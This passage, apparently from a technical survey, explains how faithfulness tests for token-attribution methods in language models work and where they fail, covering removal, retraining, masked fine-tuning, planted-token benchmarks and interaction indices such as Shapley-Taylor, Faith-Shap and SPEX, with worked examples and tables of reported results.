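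Suppose the target for the redundant review is one half, and the test removes whole tokens. With the Shapley values, the test removes "superb" and "brilliant", and the log-odds drop by 4. With the leave-one-out scores, it removes "funny" and "film", and the log-odds drop by 1.1. If all four tokens have equal scores, the test removes each with probability one half, and the average drop is 4·(1/4) + 1/2 + 0.1/2, or 1.55. The adjusted test therefore ranks the three attributions sensibly, with the leave-one-out scores below the equal scores, which contain no information.

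The adjustment worked less well on real models. Huang and Chan tested two open language models, one Llama and one Mistral, on five data sets. In three of the four comparisons of average results, random scores beat all seven established methods. For soft comprehensiveness on Mistral, random scores also beat Grad-ELLM, the attribution method their paper introduces, by 0.548 to 0.491.

Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on many tokens, so removing scattered tokens disrupts it more. That could be true, but random scores also beat the established methods on Llama. Either all seven methods are worse than chance at finding important tokens, or the test measures something else.

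### Larger groups do more damage

One result points to the second explanation. Soft comprehensiveness divides the effect of removing part of the text by the effect of blanking out all of it, so a value above 1 means that the partial removal changed the output more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, random attribution scores for Llama averaged 2.38 on this measure. A few texts where blanking has little effect could inflate this average. Even so, the model's reaction to corrupted input can probably explain it, while lost evidence alone hardly can.

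This kind of damage also affects leave-one-out scores, but it grows as more is removed. Soft erasure was meant to reduce the problem, but a vector with half its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word either.

No group size obviously balances these risks. Small groups miss redundant evidence, especially when many tokens carry it. If five copies of a word could each supply the same 4 points of log-odds, a test that removed four or fewer tokens would miss their contribution. Removing larger groups can reveal such evidence but leaves only fragments of the text. Zhao and Aletras found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores rose as the selected share of tokens grew, but the tests generally became worse at distinguishing real attributions from random ones. Choosing the share with the highest scores could therefore make the test less informative.

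Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compare attributions across languages instead of removing tokens. They give a multilingual model the same sentences in English and in another language, match words with their translations, and compute Spearman's rho between the matched words' attribution scores. Both versions are natural text. If the model treats them alike, a faithful attribution should give matched words similar scores.

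Leave-one-out scores averaged 0.15 on this test and Shapley values 0.23. Gradient × input averaged 0.06 when the researchers scored each word by the mean of its numbers. With no other change, it averaged 0.72 when they used the length of the vector those numbers form, which ignores their signs. An attribution can also be consistent across languages without being faithful. One that scored words by rarity would probably do well on translations, even though it never used the model.

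## Can retraining or planted evidence give a more reliable answer?

Removing tokens can distort a test's results if the model wasn't trained on inputs with missing tokens. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by training models on such inputs. Others plant evidence in the data, so that they know in advance which tokens an attribution method should identify.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a test for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measured its accuracy. If the attribution found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after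 removing random ones.

Their control experiment shows why they retrained. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most pictures, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input.

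Retraining also changed which attributions looked good. Gradients and integrated gradients seemed to work when the researchers tested the original network, but they did no better than random after retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of a picture, did far better than random.

This test also fails when tokens are redundant. Suppose every positive review in a data set contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and a classifier has learned to rely only on "superb". A correct attribution gives "superb" a high score and "brilliant" zero. If we delete "superb" from every review and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "brilliant" instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct attribution looks no better than a random one.

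This attribution would have passed the leave-one-out test, because deleting "superb" changes the original classifier's output. ROAR can fail when two words are interchangeable in the data, even if the model uses only one of them, whereas the leave-one-out test fails when the model itself treats two words as interchangeable.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone. They suggest removing different proportions of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This method can reveal a redundant set if the attribution ranks all of the set's members highly, but the correct attribution in the example ranks "brilliant" near the bottom.

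### Recomputing the attribution

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and tried to fix the problem with redundancy in a version called Recursive ROAR. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it", the second sentence still gives away the sentiment after "great" is masked.

1. Train a model and compute the attribution for every text.
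2. Mask the highest-ranked 10% of tokens.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute the attribution again, now for the new model, and mask another 10%.
5. Repeat until every token is masked.

In the example with "superb" and "brilliant", the new classifier relies on "brilliant", so the recomputed attribution ranks it first. The next round removes it, and accuracy falls as it should.

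Recomputing the scores doesn't help an attribution that gives both decisive words zero. In the earlier classifier, v = 4·(a or b) + 1·c + 0.1·d, leave-one-out first removes "funny", which scores 1. If retraining leaves the formula unchanged, the recomputed scores are 0 for "superb", 0 for "brilliant" and 0.1 for "film", so "film" goes next. "Superb" and "brilliant" still come last, as they did without recomputing.

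Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight of Jain and Wallace's data sets, using the same BiLSTM design and RoBERTa. They summarise each result by a relative area between curves:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked).

Zero means the attribution did no better than random, and 100% means the first removal brought performance down to the fully masked level. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs.

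| Data set | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Integrated gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

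No method was best for every dataset and model. Integrated gradients did worse than random on SNLI with the BiLSTM but had the highest score there with RoBERTa. On the diabetes records, which contain a lot of repetition, gradients beat random removal only when the researchers recomputed the attribution.

Attention did much better on some data sets than you would expect from its leave-one-out correlations. Jain and Wallace found similar taus on the diabetes and anaemia records, but in this test attention scored 66.5% on one and 7.6% on the other. It scored 66.5% to 77.7% on the three bAbI tasks, where its taus were lower. The tests measure different things, so these scores don't prove the taus wrong.

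Removing 10% of the tokens at a time can still leave duplicates behind. When the researchers instead removed one token at a time in gradient order, RoBERTa's accuracy on the third bAbI task was about 30% after ten removals. In the main experiment, it was still about 65% after the first 10%, or roughly 30 tokens, had been removed. Retraining after every removal takes too much computing to do for whole texts.

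### A different model, with extra clues

The most serious objection is that a retrained model is no longer the model the attribution was meant to explain. Two training runs can produce models that rely on different words. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture on a task and can't evaluate a particular trained model. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image attributions, similarly notes that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the data set, though it used ROAR for one of its own comparisons.

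Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. That is plausible for a well-trained network, but the drop shows only that the inputs contained information about the label that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. An attribution method might do very well on ROAR without running the model, just by scoring words by how strongly they correlate with a label in the training data.

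The pattern of removals can also reveal the label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and an attribution ranks it highly only in those. After masking, "and" remains only in negative reviews, so the retrained model can use it to recognise them. Performance may then rise even though the texts contain fewer words. Madsen and colleagues suspect that this happened to RoBERTa on the third bAbI task, where performance rose slightly at 60% masking. They argue that such leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can likewise use the positions of missing pixels in images.

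*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. This may be partly because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a map that removes a whole region leaves less for the new network to use than one that removes scattered points. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects.

Retraining also takes considerable compute, whereas a leave-one-out test requires no training. The experiments involved training five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, or 2,700 in all.

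### Making masks familiar in advance

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid repeated retraining by preparing the model for masked tokens before testing any attributions. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch of texts intact. For each text in the other half, they choose a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and mask that share of its tokens. They can then test the same model that people would use instead of a retrained substitute.

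They did this with RoBERTa on 16 data sets and found no loss of performance on unmasked texts. With every token masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the specially trained models matched that baseline. A statistical test of activity inside the network also found no consistent sign that the masked texts were out-of-distribution for the specially trained models, although such a test can't prove that inputs are in-distribution.

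The researchers then masked tokens in steps, recomputing the attribution each time, and compared the loss of performance with the loss from random masking. The table gives some of their RACU scores, in per cent.

| Attribution | SST-2 | bAbI, task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the best masking order | 187.3 | 139.2 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
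| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |

Scores can exceed 100% because signed attributions make it possible to mask only the evidence for the right answer. The remaining evidence may then push the model towards a wrong answer, which lowers performance more than masking everything does.

Leave-one-out did very well, but it has an advantage because it masks tokens just as the test does. The researchers also recomputed its scores at every step, while the rank correlation uses a single list computed on the full text, so the result is weak evidence of how well that list would do. The beam search optimises the test result directly, so its high score is expected.

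This approach requires control over fine-tuning, so it can't test a model that somebody else has already trained in the ordinary way. It also doesn't transfer directly to text-generating models, which usually have no mask token.

Training with masks removes the distribution problem, but words can still interact. A classifier could train on all 16 versions of the four-word review thousands of times and still compute 4·(a or b), which would leave "superb" and "brilliant" with leave-one-out scores of zero. Training with masks may even create redundancy, because a model often given "brilliant" without "superb" predicts better if it can use either word.

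### Removing only part of the explanation

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines training on random masks with a limit on how much of the input the test removes. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of their elements missing, up to a maximum β. Because these masks don't depend on any attribution, one copy can be used to test all the attributions, and the masks don't reveal the label in the way that ROAR's can.

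One test of an attribution removes a random fraction α of its s highest-ranked elements, but never more than a share β of the whole input. For a text of 100 tokens with s = 40, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it removes ten of the top 40 tokens. Without the limit it would remove 20. The test averages the change in accuracy over random choices of which elements to remove, and a matching test removes low-ranked elements instead.

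F-Fidelity was tested on attributions whose correct order was known. These were made by adding increasing amounts of noise to an established attribution, on the assumption that more noise makes it worse. A perfect test would give a Spearman correlation of −1 when it removes the highest-ranked pixels. On CIFAR-100 images with GradCAM attributions, F-Fidelity scored −0.60 and ROAR scored 0.99, which means ROAR almost always ranked the noisier attributions as better.

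On text, F-Fidelity had no clear advantage over ordinary removal, which could already detect added noise. With an LSTM (a network that reads text in order) on SST-2 film reviews, the correlations for both methods were all 1.00, −1.00 or −0.99, and the results for yes-or-no questions were about as good.

Partial removal can also have the same weakness as leave-one-out. Suppose the test removes one of the top two tokens in the redundant review and measures the log-odds. The Shapley values rank "superb" and "brilliant" highest, and removing either one changes nothing. The leave-one-out scores rank "funny" and "film" highest, and removing one of them lowers the log-odds by 0.55 on average. The test would therefore score the leave-one-out attribution higher, even though it misses the decisive words. Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy instead of log-odds, and neither removal would change accuracy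 in this example.

### Planting the answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) judge attributions without removing tokens. They add artificial tokens to some training texts and make these tokens determine the label. If the model learns the rule, a faithful attribution should rank the artificial tokens first.

They used three kinds of rule:

- **One token:** one artificial token always means class 0 and another always means class 1.
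- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the class only if a third artificial token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the class depends on which comes first.

The altered data sets were 20% larger than the originals, and the extra texts followed the planted rule. For the two-token rules, the researchers also put single artificial tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. The presence of an artificial token was therefore not enough to mark a text as artificial, which encouraged the model to learn the whole rule.

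They then checked that the models had learned to use the planted tokens. On new texts that all contained these tokens, their BERT and LSTM models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the other words did not help predict these labels.

The table gives precision, the share of planted tokens that an attribution ranks first (for a one-token rule) or in the top two (for a two-token rule).

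| Model and attribution | SST-2, one token | SST-2, in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
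| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

"Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector for each token, and LIME here uses 3,000 altered copies of each text. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the planted token every time when the rule needed one token, but the method's precision fell to as low as 0.35 when the rule needed two tokens in an IMDB review. A method that passes the one-token test may therefore fail when the rule depends on a combination of tokens.

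Gradient length was by far the best of these methods on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half the tokens in the two-token rules. Even a small change, averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vectors instead of taking the vectors' length, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the data sets and rules.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out. It would probably do well on their rules, because deleting any planted token breaks the rule. Unlike Brom's pairs of invented words, their rules include no redundant tokens.

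### Mixing real sentences

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) avoids artificial tokens by joining real sentences from different classes. A text might contain two positive and two negative film-review sentences in random order. An attribution for the positive class should give positive scores to tokens in the positive sentences and negative scores to tokens in the negative ones. The test uses only sentences that the model classifies correctly when it sees them individually.

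They add up the scores in each sentence, keeping positive and negative scores separate, and divide by the sentence's length. The TextFocus score is the share of the total, ignoring signs, that comes from positive scores in the positive sentence and negative scores in the negative sentence. Suppose that after that division the positive sentence has 0.3 in positive scores and 0.1 in negative ones, and the negative sentence has 0.1 and 0.5. The TextFocus score is (0.3 + 0.5)/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 0.8.

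Mariotti and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three versions of DistilBERT, each fine-tuned for a different classification task. They found integrated gradients the best overall, considering both faithfulness and the computation required. In the planted-token tests, however, integrated gradients did much worse than gradient length on BERT, so the two approaches lead to different recommendations.

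TextFocus gives credit for finding the right sentence, even if the attribution highlights the wrong words in it. If the redundant review were one of the positive sentences, its leave-one-out scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0.1 would all count as correct, despite the zeros for "superb" and "brilliant". A negative sentence can also contain some praise. A faithful attribution should mark that praise as positive, but TextFocus would count this as an error. The joined texts have no gaps, but they may still be out of distribution for a model fine-tuned on single sentences.

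### Does a planted rule resemble natural evidence?

Planted tokens come closest to providing a known answer, and Madsen and colleagues considered this approach the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed. But they warned that a model can behave very differently on texts with planted evidence than on texts without it. An attribution that works on the planted texts may therefore fail on ordinary ones.

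High accuracy shows that the model uses the planted tokens, but not that it processes them as it would ordinary evidence. A planted token is new to the model, has no other meaning and predicts the label perfectly. Words like "superb" already have a meaning from earlier training, and their effect depends on the surrounding text. A review also usually contains several such words, whereas Bastings and colleagues made sure that no other evidence could predict the label.

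Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT learned to ignore most of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the rest of the phrase, much like a token in a two-token rule. The planted tests are good evidence about which attribution to use for finding that kind of shortcut. They are weaker evidence about a review whose sentiment is spread over many words, because the tests contained nothing like it.

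## Can interactions be scored and tested directly?

An attribution with one number per word can't show that "superb" and "brilliant" are interchangeable. It has to split the 4 points of log-odds between them, count the points twice or leave them out. Some explanation methods avoid this by scoring pairs and larger groups of words as well as single words.

### Scoring a pair

The Möbius term for a pair measures what the two tokens do jointly when the rest of the text is missing. It is −4 for "superb" and "brilliant" and +4 for "must" and "see". To measure the pairwise effect in fuller texts, a researcher can keep a set T of other tokens in place:

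Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {a, b}) − v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T ∪ {b}) + v(T).

With T empty, Δ(T) is the Möbius term. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages Δ(T) over all possible contexts T. Imagine treating the pair as a single item, shuffling it together with the other tokens, and letting T be whatever comes before the pair. For a text of n tokens, each context of t tokens then has the weight

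t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

In the redundant review, the other words are "funny" and "film". Each can be present or absent, which gives four contexts. The pairwise effect is −4 in all four, so the index is −4. In the "must see" review the index is +4, and every other pair in either review scores zero.

The interaction between "superb" and "brilliant" depends on context when a third word, say "wonderful", could also supply the same 4 points. Without "wonderful", the interaction is still −4, but with it the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0. The index gives each case a weight of one half, so it equals −2. A researcher who only deleted pairs from the full text would find no interaction, just as leave-one-out finds no effect when two words are interchangeable.

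### Making the scores add up

The Shapley values for the redundant review already add up to its total effect, 5.1. Adding the pair's index of −4 brings the sum to 1.1, so a list that combines Shapley values with this index no longer adds up to the total effect.

Two other indices fix this. For both, the researcher first chooses the largest group size to report, here two. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives each word its effect on an empty text and divides everything else among the pairs. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) finds the word and pair scores whose sums best fit the model's outputs on all subsets, while requiring an exact match for the full and empty texts.

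The two indices agree on the redundant review, where only pairs interact. They differ when "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" can each supply the same 4 points:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with Shapley interaction index | 1.33 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 4.00 | −2.67 | 4.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 3.33 | −2.00 | 4.00 |

The correct output is 4 with any one, two or three of the words. Adding up the Shapley-Taylor scores gives 4 for one word but 5.33 for two. The Faith-Shap scores give 3.33 and 4.67. Both are wrong, but each is closer to 4 than 5.33 is.

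Tsai and colleagues argue for their index, Faith-Shap, with an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 to friction. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the loss from friction. The Shapley interaction index gives zero, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, which suggests that people help one another. But Shapley-Taylor also gives each person a score of zero, which is what one person achieves alone. Which index is better depends on whether the reader cares more about small groups or large ones.

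### A cheap check for interactions

The comparison that separates redundant tokens from inactive ones can also detect interactions without scoring any pairs. It subtracts a token's effect on an empty text from its leave-one-out score:

gap(i) = LOO(i) − [v({i}) − v(∅)] = Σ m(T), summing over every T that contains i and at least one other token.

| Text | Token | Removed from full text | Added alone | Gap |
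|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant review | superb | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Redundant review | funny | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Must see" review | must | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| "Not good" | good | −2 | 3 | −5 |

For a 179-word review, this adds 180 runs to the leave-one-out test. The gap also works when more than two words are interchangeable. With "wonderful" added to the review, "superb" still has a gap of −4.

A gap shows that a token interacts with others, but not which ones. Deleting the token and recomputing the other leave-one-out scores can identify them, as it does for "superb" and "brilliant". But if the text also contained "wonderful", deleting one of the three words would not change the other scores.

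A gap of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel. If one word overlaps with a second by 4 points and gains 4 points in combination with a third, its own gap is zero, while the second and third words have gaps of −4 and +4.

### Testing the scores on planted pairs

Brom used the invented words planted in Laya to test whether such scores can detect redundancy. Besides the interchangeable pair, he planted one token that determined an intent by itself and two tokens that determined another intent only when they appeared together. The model learned all three rules in each of three training runs.

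For the redundant pair, Brom compared how well several methods classified the evidence as unique, redundant, joint or absent. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE | 0.889 |
| Sign of the gap | 0.773 |
| Exact Möbius terms | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs | 0.300 |

HEDGE, the padding-based method from Ju and colleagues' comparison, scores groups of words hierarchically. All the methods except the exact Möbius terms used probabilities rounded to two decimals, like Jev's.

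The gap did fairly well given how few runs it needs. For an eight-word request, it takes 18 runs, while the exact Shapley interaction index takes 256. The Möbius terms did worse than the gap even though they were computed from unrounded outputs, perhaps because a pair's term depends on only four runs, all on nearly empty texts. The Bayesian model was meant to infer the effects behind the rounded values, and Brom suspects that rounding left its estimates too uncertain to reveal an interaction.

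These results apply only to redundancy and don't show whether the methods can detect conjunctions. The Möbius terms had the pattern the rule implied in every request with the redundant pair, but in only 35% to 38% of requests with the single token and 3% to 6% of those with the joint pair. Each token of the joint pair moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4 on its own, while the interaction was about 17. That still looks mostly like a conjunction, so the check may have been strict, but Brom treated only the redundant pair as a known answer.

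A model that follows a planted rule accurately may still combine the tokens differently from how the rule is written.

### Finding interactions in long texts

The exact Shapley interaction index needs the output on all 2ⁿ subsets. For short texts, this can take fewer runs than estimating. Brom's requests needed a median of 64 runs, compared with 514 for the version of KernelSHAP he used, and testing every subset of a request on Jev cost about $0.0006.

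Longer texts need a different approach. Kang and colleagues report that existing methods for scoring interactions become impractical at around 20 features. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, so even these small groups are too many to test.

Their method, SPEX, relies on the assumption that only a few groups matter. It writes the output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each group:

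v(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of words of T present in S) · F(T).

This is a Fourier transform. For the part of the redundant review that depends on "superb" and "brilliant", the coefficients are 3 for the empty group and −1 for each of the two words and for the pair. With only "superb" present, the sum is 3 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 4, the correct value. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to Möbius terms because they don't amplify small irregularities in the model's outputs, as Möbius terms can.

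SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind that recovers a message from a noisy signal. An important group of words changes the outputs in a pattern that identifies its members, so SPEX can find the group without testing every candidate. For 100 words and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs.

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using their finding that important groups usually contain important smaller ones. Their method, ProxySPEX, has four steps:

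1. Run the model on copies of the text with random words masked.
2. Train a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs from the masks, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which needs no further runs of the language model.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves the predictions, refit them to the original outputs.

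ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Counting the time to fit the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times faster on DistilBERT and five times faster on a larger model that matches images with captions. It still needs many more runs than leave-one-out. For a 256-word text, the experiments used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks, while leave-one-out needs 257 runs.

The trees can miss an interaction whose smaller parts have no effect on average. Suppose the output is 4 higher when exactly one of two words is present. Adding either word then raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, so neither word looks important by itself. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions like this.

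### Checking the predictions

Both papers test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output on new masks:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)².

An explanation scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 new masks for each text, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000.

Butler and colleagues say that Shapley-based scores can have an R² below zero, but this makes the scores look worse than they are. The new masks remove about half the words, like the masks used to fit SPEX, ProxySPEX and the simpler formulas they were compared with. Shapley values weight subsets differently, which puts them at a disadvantage. Ju and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for methods tested with an unfamiliar kind of removal. The comparison between formulas with and without interactions is fairer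 because the researchers fitted both to random masks.

Kang and colleagues also used questions for which people had marked the sentences needed to answer them. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction indices did. In one text of 128 sentences, its top group of three was exactly the three people had marked. This is encouraging, but agreement with human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

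Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, and asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified an interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too influenced by the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

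### What single scores can't match

Ancona and colleagues showed that several attribution methods can match the effect of every possible removal only if the model is linear. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) later examined how far off even the best possible list of single-feature scores must be.

Their simplest example is the product of d inputs, all equal to 1. Removing any input, or any group of inputs, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each score should therefore be 1, but the scores in every group should also add up to 1. With two inputs scored a and b, the total error is

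|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|,

which is never less than 1, because (1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a − b) = 1.

You et al. calculated the minimum total error for up to 20 inputs and found that it grew roughly exponentially. They conjecture that this trend continues for more inputs. However, most of the growth comes from the number of groups, which doubles with each added input. Their fitted curve gives a total of about 185,000 for 20 inputs, which averages 0.18 for each of the roughly one million groups, compared with 0.25 for two inputs. The average error therefore doesn't grow with the number of inputs, although 0.18 is still large when the true change is 1.

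A second example uses the sum of two products that share a third of the inputs, and measures the error when groups of inputs are added to a blank input. The total error again grows roughly exponentially, but here it is a poor measure of the quality of the scores. With 18 inputs, giving every input a score of zero produces a total error of only 128 across 262,144 groups, because the output is almost always zero.

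Scoring groups of inputs eliminates the error. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups, one for each set of inputs it multiplies together. The "must see" review needs only three scores: 4 for "must see", 3 for "funny" and 0.1 for "film".

Interaction scores are a less compact way to describe redundancy. Two interchangeable words need three scores, 4 for each word and −4 for the pair. Five interchangeable words need 31 scores, one for every combination, even though the rule is just that any one of the five is enough.

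You et al. also built models that make predictions from groups of features. One trained component selects up to 20 groups, an existing network makes a prediction from each group separately, and another component weights and sums the predictions. The groups' contributions add up to the output by design, so this doesn't need testing. But they explain the new model, not the original network, and they don't show how the features within a group interact.

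For comparison, You and colleagues converted existing attribution methods into models that predict from a single group, the top-scoring 20% of features. One of these methods was Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu designed in 2020 to attribute predictions to interactions as well as single features.

### What the reader loses

A heat map of a 179-word review shows 179 scores, which a reader can take in at a glance, but the review has 15,931 pairs of words. Even the roughly 200 terms that ProxySPEX needed for film reviews are too many to read one by one, and there is no obvious way to shade a word that belongs to several groups. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both list this difficulty among the limitations of their methods.

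Interaction scores are also easier to misread. A score of −4 for "superb" and "brilliant" means that the second word adds nothing once the first is there, but a reader could take it to mean that the pair makes the review more negative. The scores for single words change meaning too. "Superb" has a Shapley value of 2 but a Faith-Shap score of 4, because Faith-Shap records the overlap separately.

Most readers would find "either 'superb' or 'brilliant' adds 4" clearer than separate scores of 4, 4 and −4. But a person or another program has to recognise that pattern in the scores and describe it.
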